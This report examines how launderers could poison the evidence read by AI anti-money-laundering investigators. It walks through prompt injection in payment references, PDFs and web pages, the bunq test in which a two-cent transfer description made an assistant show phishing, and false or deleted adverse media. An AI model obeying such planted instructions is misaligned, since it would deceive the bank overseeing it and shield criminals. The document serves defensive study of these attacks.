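# How fraudsters can poison the evidence that AI financial-crime investigators read, and which defences last

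## How an AI investigator works a case, and who writes what it reads

Money laundering means moving criminal proceeds through ordinary accounts and businesses until they pass for honest income. Banks and payment firms have a legal duty to look for it, and these checks are called anti-money laundering (AML). Monitoring software screens transactions and raises an alert when something looks odd. An investigator then gathers what the firm knows about the customer, looks for an innocent explanation, and either closes the alert or escalates it to a more senior colleague. If the suspicion remains, the firm files a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the authorities.

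Until recently people did nearly all of this investigating, but investigative agents now do part of it. These are AI systems, built on a language model, that gather the evidence on an alert and then recommend, or decide, whether to close or escalate it. *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), a paper from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the city's banking supervisor, reports that many banks already use AI in monitoring and investigation. Bretton AI, a company that sells such agents, lists Robinhood, Mercury and Lead Bank among its customers. The attraction is largely cost. In PYMNTS's *AI Moves Compliance From Detection to Investigation* (2026), Baran Ozkan, who runs the compliance-software firm Flagright, estimated that resolving a false alarm costs $10 to $30, and a large institution handles millions of alerts a year.

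The people under investigation wrote, arranged or paid for much of what these agents read. Evidence poisoning means planting, altering or hiding such material so that the investigator reaches the conclusion the adversary wants. Some of it is prompt injection, which is text inside the evidence that the model follows as if it were an instruction, and some is false evidence, which contains no instruction but misleads the model when it treats the evidence as true. How well either works depends on the steps of an investigation and the inputs to each.

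### One alert, from flag to report

OpenAI's *AML Analysis with the Agents SDK on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a worked example for developers, contains a small invented case. Northstar Imports LLC, a home goods wholesaler, deposits $9,200, $9,500 and $9,800 in cash on 4 May 2026, the last at 13:40. At 16:10 it wires $28,200 to a supplier in Britain, about 99% of the $28,500 it deposited that day.

Under the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) of 1970, US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day. Splitting up a larger sum to avoid that report is a crime called structuring, so monitoring rules flag cash transactions just under $10,000. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, gives examples of such filters, one for cash between $7,000 and $10,000 and another for small sums that reach a substantial total over about 15 days.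 Alerts also come from bank staff who notice something unusual and from police inquiries.

An alert proves very little. *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), from the US Treasury bureau FinCEN, says that deposits near the $10,000 line do not by themselves oblige a bank to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the bureau. The bank must file when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that transactions of $5,000 or more involve laundering or aim to evade the reporting rules. The FFIEC manual gives a further ground for filing, which applies when a transaction has no apparent lawful purpose and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the available facts. This ground matters a good deal for evidence poisoning because a reasonable explanation removes it, and the customer is the person best placed to supply one.

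So the investigator looks for explanations, starting with the know-your-customer (KYC) file, which holds the identity, ownership and business checks that the bank made when Northstar opened its account. The investigator then reads the transaction history and any invoices or contracts the company has sent in, and finally searches the web for adverse media, meaning public reports that link a person or company to crime or misconduct. *KYBench* (Ahn, Eber and Jagarlamudi, 2026) puts an analyst's time on one review of a business at 30 to 90 minutes and identifies the open-ended web search as the bottleneck.

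Most firms divide the work into two levels. A first-line (L1) review takes five to ten minutes and a second-line (L2) investigation two to eight hours, according to *AML Alert Investigation Workflow*, a guide from the software vendor Sanction Scanner. The bank can then close the alert as a false positive, monitor the customer more closely, file a SAR, or end the relationship. Bretton AI (2026) aims its agents at the high-volume first line and leaves the second to human investigators with software support. It says its agent at Meso, a customer, closes clear false positives itself and passes the rest to staff with the sources it has collected. It also claims that escalations from the first line fell by about 95% at another customer, an unnamed fintech. If that figure is right, about nineteen in twenty of the cases that used to reach a senior analyst there now end with the first-line decision.

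If the bank decides to report, it normally has 30 calendar days after detecting the suspicious facts to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). The core of the SAR is a written narrative of who did what, when, where and how.

In OpenAI's example, the model fetches the customer profile and transactions, runs a fixed set of checks, and proposes an assessment. Ordinary code then recalculates every figure in the assessment, because a model can cite three real transactions and still make up their total. A human reviewer decides whether drafting may begin, and the example ends well before filing. In the sample output for Northstar, the model recommends escalation and notes one gap, the unverified source of the cash. The recalculation guards against a model that misreports its evidence, but it wouldn't expose a forged sales ledger that Northstar supplied to fill that gap, because the arithmetic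 would still be correct.

### Co-Investigator AI

*Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes a much fuller design that turns raw alert data into a draft SAR. The researchers first gave case data directly to general-purpose models, which handled simple cases but invented transactions and interactions in complicated ones. The researchers then split the job among many smaller agents.

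An ingestion layer first turns transaction records, account details and risk signals into structured summaries, and a separate model masks names and other confidential details before any text goes to an outside language model. A crime-type agent scans the structured records and free text for red flags, then uses conventional statistical classifiers to rank the likely crimes, from money-mule schemes to elder fraud. A planning agent uses that ranking to choose which specialist agents to start. One looks at the speed and volume of payments, another at countries, and another at the locations from which the customer logged in or paid. A fourth reads what customers write in their messages to the firm and in the notes attached to their transactions.

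An external intelligence agent searches news feeds, sanctions lists and media reports, choosing its sources as it goes. A narrative agent then writes a draft that includes whatever the search found. A validation agent compares the amounts, dates, jurisdictions and identities in the draft with the parsed data and the specialists' findings, and flags any mismatch. A human investigator edits the result. The system stores past narratives and their outcomes in long-term memory and uses them to draft and check later cases.

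Outside text enters at several points, but only the web and news search looks like an outside source. Transaction notes arrive inside the bank's own records. The memory is a subtler route, because a false statement that survives into a finished narrative can come back later as precedent.

The validation step is the part of the design most likely to reassure a bank. The checks that Naik and colleagues describe compare the draft with the evidence, but they do not test whether the evidence is genuine. A draft that repeats a forged invoice will probably pass, and arguably ought to, since it accurately reports what is in the file.

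Six experienced investigators from a global fintech company rated the drafts. They gave completeness 3.52 out of 5 and time savings 3.06, with much higher marks for some of the specialists (5.00 for spotting location anomalies). These ratings are a small group's opinions about usefulness, on cases in which nobody was trying to fool the system. They also cover only draft reports, while a launderer cares far more about the alerts that never reach a draft.

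### Who controls the evidence

For a defender, sorting evidence by who can change it is more useful than sorting it by format or database.

| Who controls it | Examples | What an adversary needs in order to shape it |
|---|---|---|
| The subject writes it | Payment references, onboarding forms, uploaded invoices and contracts, messages to the bank | An account |
| Anyone can write it | Web pages, customer reviews, press releases | A website or a login, and some way to make the search find it |
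| The subject files it with a third party | Entries in company registers | A filing, usually a fee, and perhaps a false statement to an authority |
| The bank records it | Balances, amounts, timestamps, device and location logs | Real money and real devices, or access to the bank's systems |

Nearly everything in the Northstar file is either information supplied by a customer or the bank's own records. "Wholesale home goods" is the kind of description a customer enters on a form, while the amounts and times come from the bank. At a real bank, the description of the payee as an overseas supplier would be based on something the payer typed or sent in.

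One row of a transaction table can have two authors, because the bank writes the amount and the time while the customer writes the reference. When a language model receives the row as a single run of text, nothing marks which part the customer wrote. A test involving the Dutch bank bunq used this reference field. Even more people can write web evidence, which tools such as an adverse-media agent from Luxembourg depend on, because the writer need not be a customer. Company registers look more official, but how much their staff verify before publishing a filing varies from country to country, and in many places they have verified little.

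Records that the bank makes itself are the hardest to falsify, but the customer may have staged the events they record. For example, the bank can be sure that $9,800 arrived at 13:40 on 4 May. The customer chose the amount and the time, however, and can choose them with the monitoring rules in mind.

The agent also reads the bank's own conclusions in investigators' notes, closed alerts and past SARs. These are bank records, but each is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. Suppose an agent closed an alert last year because of a forged contract. This year's agent finds a note that the trade was documented, and the note carries the bank's authority even though it is based on a forgery.

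### What adversaries want, and what they get to see

The most obvious aim is wrongful closure, where the investigator closes an alert about real crime as innocent. The launderer can't easily tell whether this has worked. Banks must not tip off the subject of a SAR, so for some time the account can keep working whether the bank has closed the alert or filed a report. Signs of failure come later and are indirect, such as a request for documents, a frozen payment, or a letter ending the relationship. FFIEC has examiners check whether a bank's procedures include considering closure of accounts with continuing suspicious activity, so persistent failure tends to become visible. A launderer with a single account learns slowly this way, but one with two hundred accounts, each with a slightly different cover story, can wait a few months and see which ones survive.

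When a case is wrongly closed, the bank may learn less from it than the launderer. FinCEN confirmed in October 2025 that US banks have no duty to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). If a bank does document one, a short statement is usually enough. The only record of a wrongly closed case may therefore be one sentence, and there may be no victim who knows enough to complain.

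Other adversaries want to incriminate somebody else. They might be business rivals, extortionists, or launderers who need the trail to end at a stranger. They use evidence that anyone can write and payments that anyone can send. The victim may lose an account without ever hearing why. US law protects a bank from civil liability for filing SARs and for not telling the person concerned. Few banks would report much without this protection, but it removes lawsuits as a way for mistakes to come to light. The attacker also learns little about the outcome, unless the victim's account closes or the victim complains in public.

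The remaining aim is to overload the bank with alerts, so that the ones that matter get a hurried look or wait in a queue. Ozkan estimates that a bank would spend $100,000 to $300,000 clearing ten thousand spurious alerts. The bank cannot simply raise its alert thresholds until the queue is manageable, because the FFIEC tells examiners to verify that banks have enough staff and do not set alert volumes solely to fit the staff they have. An attacker with this aim gets the worst feedback, because nobody outside the bank sees the queue. The best available sign of success is probably that the bank has become slow to ask questions.

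AI agents make it harder for fraudsters to overload first-line review, because each review costs little. But a persuasive trick that works on an agent once will probably work on every alert that the same agent handles, whereas a story that fooled one tired analyst might not have fooled the next.

### How well agents do when nobody interferes

Any measure of poisoning needs a baseline, because an agent that closes the wrong alerts even when nobody has tampered with the evidence already makes fraud easier. In December 2026 Bretton AI released L1 AML Bench, a test of 14 leading models on 79 first-line alert investigations. A model passed a case only if it correctly decided whether to escalate and wrote an accurate record that the bank could defend. Requiring both is sensible, because an examiner may later ask how the bank reached its view, and a muddled rationale wouldn't help the bank answer,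 even if the decision was correct.

*Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) reports that the best model, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 43% of the cases, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon (40%), Claude Opus 5.5 (37%), GPT-6 Astra (34%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (33%). Across all the models, decisions matched those of human analysts 65% of the time, but only 28% of attempts also met the standard for the record. More than half of the right decisions therefore came with inadequate reasoning or documentation. The 79 cases included 24 that every model failed.

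A 65% match rate is less impressive than it sounds, because tossing a coin would match the analysts half the time if the only choices are to close or to escalate. The models are also scored against the analysts' decisions, and analysts make mistakes, so the models may be right in some of the cases where the two disagree.

Bretton sells banks AI agents that run on top of general-purpose models, so it benefits commercially when those models score poorly. That is a reason to treat the headline score with caution. The pattern of errors is more informative. For 11 of the 14 models, at least 70% of wrong decisions were errors of judgement rather than of data. The model had often noticed the warning signs but still drawn the wrong conclusion. Eight of the 14 missed necessary escalations more often than they flagged innocent activity, so they already lean towards the mistake that helps launderers.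 The average pass rate fell to 13% on cases with ten or more counterparties, and a launderer can add counterparties without lying.

Academic work on tracing cryptocurrency is consistent with this. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running on GPT-6 Astra on 24 real cases. The agent started each case with some known transfers and could query the surrounding blockchain records for up to 50 rounds. On average, 81% of the transfers it submitted belonged to the case, and it found 60% of the relevant transfers. But in the three largest cases (Upbit, PlusToken and Bybit), each with more than 48,000 relevant transfers, it found under 2% of them. At least 85% of what it submitted in those three cases was correct, so a supervisor who spot-checked the submissions would have been satisfied without learning that more than 98% of the relevant transfers were missing.

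Size was not the only cause of failure. In the BadgerDAO case, the agent's queries returned all 189 relevant transfers, but it submitted only six, one of which was correct. Fu and colleagues ran each of the 24 cases only once, so any single result, including this one, could be a fluke. The amount of text the model processed also varied almost eightyfold across the cases, which suggests that an adversary who wants to overload an AI investigator would do better with a few sprawling cases than with many small ones.

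*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) presents a triage system that must base its reasoning on evidence it cites. The system scored 0.98 out of 1 for citation validity, but 0.62 on the escalation decision itself, a measure that penalises both missed and needless escalations. Banks should want careful citation because it makes decisions easier to audit, but it seems to be a weak guide to whether a decision is right.

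These results all measure performance on static cases, where no adversary adapts to the agent. The agent also makes so many mistakes on its own that a wrongful closure caused by an adversary looks like any other, which makes the defender's job harder.

### Four questions for any defence

An adaptive attacker learns how a defence works and changes the attack to get past it. Spammers did this to mail filters for decades, and financial criminals have done it to monitoring thresholds since they were introduced. A defence's success against last year's attacks is therefore weak evidence that it will stop next year's. The answers to four questions are better evidence of whether it will last.

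1. Can the attacker test against it cheaply? Anyone can rent the kinds of model that Bretton tested and rehearse a forged document against them in private, as many times as it takes. A defence that depends on something only the bank holds, such as its record of how similar customers behave, forces the attacker to rehearse on live accounts, where each attempt takes time and may cost an account.

2. Does passing it cost the attacker something every time? Rewording a payment reference is free. Keeping up a company that really trades is expensive, and the expense recurs with each new company. A check that the attacker beats with a cost can remain useful even though the attacker beats it, provided the cost exceeds what the laundering brings in.

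3. Does it cover false evidence as well as instructions? A filter that removes every hidden command would leave Northstar's forged sales ledger untouched, because the ledger contains no command.

4. Does the defender learn when it fails? Somebody has to go back to closed alerts and find the ones that should have stayed open. In Bretton AI's *AI-native managed services for AML*, a sales page, the company puts the share of cases that conventional outsourced teams re-check at 5% to 15%. At 10%, a launderer whose alert an agent has wrongly closed has a nine-in-ten chance that nobody opens the file again, and the reviewer who does open it may read the same forged ledger and agree.

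## Instructions hidden in payment references, documents and web pages

Typing an instruction into a payment reference takes almost no work, unlike forging a sales ledger. This kind of prompt injection works because of how language models receive their input.

### Why a model can mistake evidence for an instruction

Ordinary banking software keeps commands separate from data. A program that prints statements copies the payment reference onto the page, and whatever the customer typed in the reference should not affect what the program does next.

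A language model does not reliably separate instructions from evidence. It receives the bank's instructions, the alert, the customer file and the transactions as one long text, and writes its answer by continuing that text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) traces the vulnerability to this design. Applications join the developer's instructions to text from outside, and nothing reliably preserves the boundary between the two. Developers can mark where the evidence begins and ends, and train models to disregard commands inside it. Both measures help, but the marks are themselves only text, and training makes a model less likely to follow such commands without guaranteeing that it won't.

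The problem is harder because good investigators also act on some of what they read. A colleague's note in the file may ask whoever handles the next alert to check the source of the cash, or an invoice may refer the reader to a contract for the delivery terms. An agent that ignored every such request would do the job badly. The model therefore has to judge who wrote a request and whether that person had the authority to make it, often with little to go on except the wording, which an adversary can choose.

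### From the reference field to the recommendation

Suppose Northstar Imports, the invented wholesaler in OpenAI's example, wanted to plant an instruction. When it wires $28,200 to Britain, it fills the payment reference with a sentence addressed to any AI system that reviews the account, instead of an invoice number. The bank's payment system stores the sentence as text, which has no effect until an alert fires.

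The investigative agent then requests Northstar's recent transactions from the bank's database. Software around the model turns each row into text (date, amount, payee, reference) and adds it to the bank's instructions. The model now has directions from both the bank and the suspect, and if it follows the suspect's, it recommends closure. Its written assessment may give an ordinary reason, perhaps that the payments are consistent with a wholesale business. A supervisor who reads only the assessment will see no sign of the planted sentence.

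Dividing the work among several agents can make a false finding harder to trace to its cause. In the Co-Investigator design, one specialist agent reads customers' messages and transaction notes, then passes on its findings. If a planted instruction misleads that agent, later agents may receive the false finding without the text that produced it. An agent with a memory may also store the instruction and read it again in later cases.

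An adversary can hide text in documents and web pages. The text that software extracts from a PDF can differ from what a person sees on the page, for example when the author has set white letters on a white background. Web pages come with comments, descriptions for search engines, and headers that the server sends ahead of the page, none of which a browser normally displays. An analyst who opens the same file or page to check the agent's work may therefore see less than the agent did. A payment reference has no formatting that could conceal text, so anyone who opens the transaction can read it, but few people will do so on a busy account.

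### The bunq test

The Dutch bank bunq has more than 20 million customers and an AI assistant in its app that answers questions about their accounts. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe how their security company, Blue41, found a way to use the assistant against a customer.

In their demonstration, the attacker sent €0.02 to the target's account and wrote an instruction in the description field. This required no malware and no access to the target's phone. The attack took effect only when the target opened the app and made a routine request, such as asking to see recent transactions. The assistant fetched the records, including the two-cent transfer, and the model followed the instruction in its description. It then showed the target a phishing message disguised as a request from the bank to log in again.

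Customers have learned to distrust such requests in emails, but this one appeared inside the bank's own app, and the assistant could have used real account details to make it more convincing.

The bank already had filters of a kind that catches crude injections with high confidence, but they missed Blue41's because it avoided stock phrases and resembled ordinary transaction data. The text looked harmless on its own and became dangerous only when the assistant combined it with other records and wrote an answer.

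Blue41 and the bank discussed several remedies: withholding the description field when a question doesn't require it, separating data from instructions more clearly, restricting the links that the assistant may produce, and watching for unusual answers. The two companies then confirmed that the bank's changes had fixed the vulnerability. Vissers and Van hamme don't say which remedies the bank adopted or how many attempts the successful instruction took, so the case proves that the attack was possible but doesn't show how often it would succeed. Blue41 sells monitoring for AI agents, which is a reason to give its enthusiasm for monitoring less weight, but there is little reason to doubt the demonstration.

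### When the reader is the bank's investigator

An attack on an investigative agent could use the same field and exploit the same weakness, but the launderer would be trying to influence the agent's conclusion rather than get a message to a customer. That makes some of the remedies from the bunq case much less useful. A ban on unapproved links would block many phishing messages, but it would not stop a recommendation to close an alert. Monitoring for unusual behaviour would not reliably catch this either, because first-line agents close alerts all day.

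Withholding the description field from an investigator is also harder to justify than withholding it from a customer's assistant, which can often list recent payments without it. An investigator needs the field to detect, for example, that forty strangers have each sent the same person money marked "rent".

The launderer is also at a disadvantage, because they usually can't see what the agent concluded and may not even know whether an agent or a person handled the case. A phisher, by contrast, finds out quickly whether a customer has entered a password.

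Fraudsters may not need to know much about the case file, however. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, tested a personal assistant running on GPT-5 that recommended one of three options to a user. The attacker provided one option and could write only the text attached to it, without seeing anything about the user. The planted text told the assistant in general terms to favour that option and to connect it with whatever it knew about the user, and the assistant worked out the personal reasons itself. Compared with neutral text, it raised the share of cases in which users accepted the option by 77, 47 and 34 percentage points in three test environments.

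A launderer could try something similar by planting a conclusion in the know-your-customer (KYC) file, hoping the agent would look for facts to support it. But the comparison is loose. In the study, other language models played the users, and the attacker's option always met the user's basic requirements, so the planted text only had to sway a choice between plausible alternatives. A bank's agent starts from an alert, which gives it some reason for suspicion. The result is probably most relevant to borderline alerts, where an honest investigator could decide either way.

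### Instructions already on the web

Investigative agents also search the open web, where a much wider range of people can write what the agents read. Khodayari and colleagues measured how often people plant instructions there. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The addresses made up about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive. Two reviewers checked the matches, labelling some near-identical ones as groups, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Searches of two databases of internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387.

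Most of these had little to do with fraud. The largest group, 8,894 injections, was meant to disrupt AI systems, usually by making them produce nonsense. Another 4,093 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material. Only 1,521 were meant to manipulate reputations, for example by promoting a product, demanding a favourable review, or telling the model to treat the page as the authoritative source on its subject. This last group matters most to a bank, because banks search for adverse media to check a subject's reputation, and the results can include the subject's own website.

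About 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that browsers don't display. Many of the others used tricks such as tiny letters or text in the same colour as the background.

To test whether the instructions worked, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. They gave each model the pages in four formats.

| What the model received | Followed the planted instruction | Failed with an error |
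|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the displayed page, with its structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The page's HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| The complete server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Models followed hidden instructions most often in plain text, probably because that format removes the clues that a sentence was hidden, such as a comment tag or a font size of zero. Small models followed 8% of the instructions in plain text, while the larger and commercial models followed between 2.4% and 3.4%. The low figures for HTML and complete responses are partly misleading, because many of those pages were too long for some of the models, which failed before the test could show whether they would follow the instructions. A bank that strips web pages down to plain text to save money may make these injections more likely to work.

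The 3% figure would be a poor estimate of a bank's own risk. Each model saw each injection once in each format, so 3% means that about three of the hundred instructions worked on it. An attacker who tested them beforehand would use only those three. The instructions were also crude. In the whole collection, 99% simply told the model to abandon its task, and 54 templates account for 95% of the cases. A search for known phrases was bound to find these and miss anything like the instruction that got past bunq's filters.

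The experiment tested only summarising, without the safeguards a bank might build around an agent. In six runs the model pointed out the malicious instruction and then followed it anyway, so a warning in an agent's notes doesn't prove that the agent ignored the instruction.

### People under review who write to the reviewer

Launderers are more like people who know that somebody is judging them, and suspect that the judge uses AI, than like most website owners.

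Academics were among the first people found hiding instructions for AI in documents. *AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Only Positive Comments* (Crouse, 2025) says that in July 2025 Nikkei Asia reporters found such instructions in 17 research papers from 14 institutions in eight countries. Smithsonian magazine reported that the instructions, in white or tiny letters, asked for things like "a positive review only". Many journals and publishers restrict the use of AI in reviewing, so the authors were counting on some reviewers to break the rules. The Decoder reported that a professor at KAIST in South Korea called the practice unacceptable and announced the withdrawal of a paper, while Waseda University in Japan defended it as a response to reviewers who use AI.

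Conference organisers then used the same trick to catch those reviewers. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how they hid an instruction in every paper submitted to ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Any AI system that followed it would include two phrases in its review, which the organisers had drawn at random from a list of 170,000. They caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. In their tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

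That is far higher than the 3.9% in the web study. The models and documents differed, but the type of request probably explains much of the gap. A model can include two phrases and still write its review, whereas most of the web injections told the model to stop what it was doing. A planted instruction in a bank's files could likewise ask for something that looks like part of an investigation, so the ICML figure may be the better guide to the risk. But the organisers, unlike a launderer, received every review and could see which instructions had worked.

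NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, repeated the method later in 2026. One reviewer, Sören Auer, converted a paper into a Word document, which made the hidden text visible, and initially rejected the paper because he assumed that its authors had planted the text. He changed his mind after finding similar text in a second paper, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). Banks could make the same mistake if they treat an instruction in a payment reference as proof of the recipient's guilt. Anyone can send a stranger a few cents with an instruction in the reference, so extortionists could use such payments to incriminate people.

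Some of these attempts are speculative. Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, reports that a man suing a medical practice in Connecticut hid instructions in a court filing in white 3-point type, asking any AI system to side with him. Somebody at the court noticed odd white space on the page. The court didn't use AI to process documents, so the instructions had no chance of working. The man called them an "audit" of the court's systems, but the judge called them "serious litigation abuse" and revoked his right to file electronically. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) says this is believed to be the first such sanction by a US court.

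The nearest parallel to a launderer is a scammer trying to get an advertisement past an AI checker. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a web page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 attempts to instruct an AI ad checker to approve it, including a false statement that a compliance team had already validated the content. The scammers had concealed and encoded the same message in many ways, presumably because only one had to get through. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a working ad checker.

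The largest sample by far comes from job applications. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ and found hidden injections in about 1% of them. They assume applicants know that software screens résumés but can't see or query it, which is roughly the position a money launderer is in.

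More than 90% of the hidden passages contained no instruction. They were mostly lists of skills or made-up experience for the software to count in the applicant's favour. Zhang and colleagues class these as prompt injection too, but they work as false evidence. According to *ResumeShield* (2026), fabricated qualifications can be more reliable than instructions because many screening systems sort a résumé into fixed fields before scoring it. That sorting may remove an instruction, while an invented qualification fits into a field. Some investigative agents also turn records into structured summaries before reasoning about them, so a launderer who tried both methods might come to prefer false facts.

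### Criminal use so far

Criminals are already planting instructions for AI systems elsewhere. The security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text designed to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, July 2026). Another company, Barracuda, found phishing emails written to manipulate both the recipient and their AI assistant (Mascellino, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, October 2026).

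*Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Proofpoint saw criminals developing and advertising prompt injection tools on closed forums. Some sellers charge by subscription. Khodayari and colleagues cite Google's finding that there were 32% more malicious injections on the web in February 2026 than in November 2025.

No documented case of a criminal using prompt injection against a bank's investigative agent appears to have become public by early December 2026. The bunq case was a security test, and it involved a customer's assistant.

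It's hard to know how reassuring this is. The other cases became known because outsiders could read the planted text on a website, in a published paper or in a court file, or because a company such as hireEZ let researchers study its records. Banks keep payment references and uploaded contracts in private files. If an injection succeeded, the alert would be closed and probably nobody would look at it again.

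Real attempts may also be rare, because many launderers already have methods that work and few can be sure that an AI system will read what they write. A sentence addressed to an AI investigator also looks very bad for the launderer if a human finds it first, as happened to the man in Connecticut.

Banks could learn more by searching their own files for such instructions. For uploaded documents, they could compare what a page displays with the text that software extracts from it, as Zhang and colleagues did. Payment references have no hidden text, so a bank would have to search them for suspicious wording and would probably miss an instruction written to look like ordinary transaction data.

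## False and missing facts in web searches and documents

Most of the job applicants who hid text in their résumés used it to list qualifications rather than to give the software instructions. A launderer can likewise mislead an investigative agent without giving it any instructions. The agent follows the bank's instructions and reasons sensibly from what it reads, but still closes an alert about real crime because some of the evidence is false or missing.

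Adversaries can add favourable material, such as flattering articles or a forged contract. They can also get unfavourable material deleted, or push it so far down the search results that nobody reads it. Some might instead plant accusations against another person. These tactics also work on human investigators, and firms were selling flattering articles and deletions long before banks had AI agents.

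### A hyphen before a surname

An investigator can examine a suspicious document, but not an article that the search never returned. In early 2026, Unit21, which sells fraud and AML software, hired the security company Doyensec to attack its platform and learned how easily articles can disappear. Perelman (2026) describes the findings in *Risk Decisions in the Era of AI*.

Unit21's agent checks for adverse media by searching the web for the customer's name, which it used to copy straight from the customer's record into the search query. Search engines treat some characters as commands, and a hyphen directly before a word makes Google leave out every page containing that word. Doyensec created a record for a well-known subject with a hyphen before the surname, so the search excluded nearly every page about that person. The agent reported no adverse media and supplied a profile of someone else.

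Unit21 has since fixed the flaw by removing such characters from names before it searches. Perelman, who works in the company's marketing team, adds that Doyensec found no prompt injection that worked from end to end, and credits the system's design. That claim deserves some caution, but the account of the flaw is more credible because a vendor has little reason to invent one in its own product.

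The model might have noticed that the stranger's profile didn't fit the customer, but careful reasoning couldn't have recovered the missing articles. In the case file, a failed search looks much like a search on an honest customer. A typing error on an onboarding form could also make a search fail and clear somebody by accident.

### How ten web pages become a score

Little is public about how commercial screening systems score people, so an academic design is easier to examine. Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank built a screening agent at the University of Luxembourg and describe it in *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (2026).

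The agent searches Google for a person's name and downloads the top ten results. For each page, a language model rates from 0 to 1 how confident it is that the page describes a person of that name, how negative the description is, and how risky the person's activities are. It gives a short justification for each score. The system then averages each of the three scores across the pages. Finally, it gives the model all the page scores and justifications, and the model produces the verdict, a score from 0 to 1 for how risky it would be to do business with this person.

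Chernakov and colleagues tried three models on four groups of people, with these mean verdicts:

| Group | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean names | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.029 |
| Holders of prominent public office, past or present | 0.073 | 0.087 | 0.063 |
| People on regulators' watchlists | 0.179 | 0.169 | 0.167 |
| People under US sanctions | 0.863 | 0.819 | 0.730 |

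The agent clearly separates the clean names from the sanctioned ones, but both groups are fairly easy. The clean names belong to prolific computer scientists, whose search results are presumably full of research papers, and sanctioned people are on a public list that a bank has to check anyway. The watchlist row, which covers people whom regulators have fined, banned or warned investors about, is closer to the cases where a web search matters. Their average is much nearer to the computer scientists' than to the sanctioned group's, so somebody with one old fine and a few bad articles may not need to hide much.

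Nobody in these tests tried to fool the agent. But Chernakov and colleagues acknowledge that it misses anything the search engine doesn't index or ranks too low, and that search engine optimisation affects what it finds.

An illustrative example, with invented scores, shows what a change in ranking could do. Suppose four of the ten pages describe a customer's involvement in fraud and score 0.9 for negativity, while the other six are harmless and score 0.05. The mean is

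(4 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.05) / 10 = 0.39.

The customer then gets three of the four adverse pages out of the top ten, and neutral pages take their places:

(1 × 0.9 + 9 × 0.05) / 10 = 0.135.

The mean has fallen by about two-thirds, although every page the agent read may be true and one of them still describes the fraud.

The model that gives the verdict receives this mean along with the one remaining score of 0.9 and the reason for it. A good investigator would take a single credible report of fraud seriously, but the design also makes consistency across pages a factor in the verdict, and one adverse page among nine harmless ones looks inconsistent. Other ways of combining the scores would give that page more weight, though none would help if the customer had removed all four adverse pages.

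The identity question also has a weakness, because its wording covers anyone with the customer's name. Ten pages about a blameless namesake could therefore score well on identity and close to zero on everything else.

### Firms that clean up reputations

Eliminalia, a Spanish reputation firm, was inventing such namesakes years before anyone built this agent. *The Gravediggers* (Rueckert, 2023) draws on nearly 50,000 of the firm's internal documents, which were leaked to the journalism group Forbidden Stories. The documents name about 1,500 current and former clients, including one convicted of laundering money for a member of the Russian mob.

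Eliminalia's staff got unwelcome articles deleted by copying them onto another website with an earlier date, then complaining to the company hosting the original that it infringed copyright. In the United States, a host that ignores such a complaint risks a lawsuit. In 2020, reporter Daniel Sánchez's investigation into a surveillance contractor was deleted this way from the small Mexican outlet Página 66. His host threatened to take the whole site offline, and he couldn't afford to fight the claim because he would have had to appear in an Arizona court.

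The technique was still used after Eliminalia was exposed. Tax Policy Associates' *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024) describes a copyright complaint against the organisation's article about a PR firm. A search for the complaint's odd wording found 180 notices with identical text, all from fake companies.

When Eliminalia couldn't get an article deleted, it tried to push it down the search results. Qurium (2023), a Swedish organisation that hosts independent news sites, traced to the firm a network of about 600 fake news websites with names such as Taiwan Times and London Uncensored. The sites carried 3,350 articles naming clients, mostly in a good light, alongside stories copied from real outlets to make the sites look genuine. In a 2019 email, an employee told a client that the firm would publish articles about an imaginary professional with the client's name, and expected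 them to reach the top search results. For a time, searches for a pilot who had been accused of working with drug cartels (all the accusations were later dropped) returned results about a chihuahua expert of the same name.

The prices seem low for anyone with large sums to launder. One client paid €110,000 and asked Eliminalia to remove about 300 articles, or roughly €370 per article. Another paid just over €12,000 for 13 articles and three search terms.

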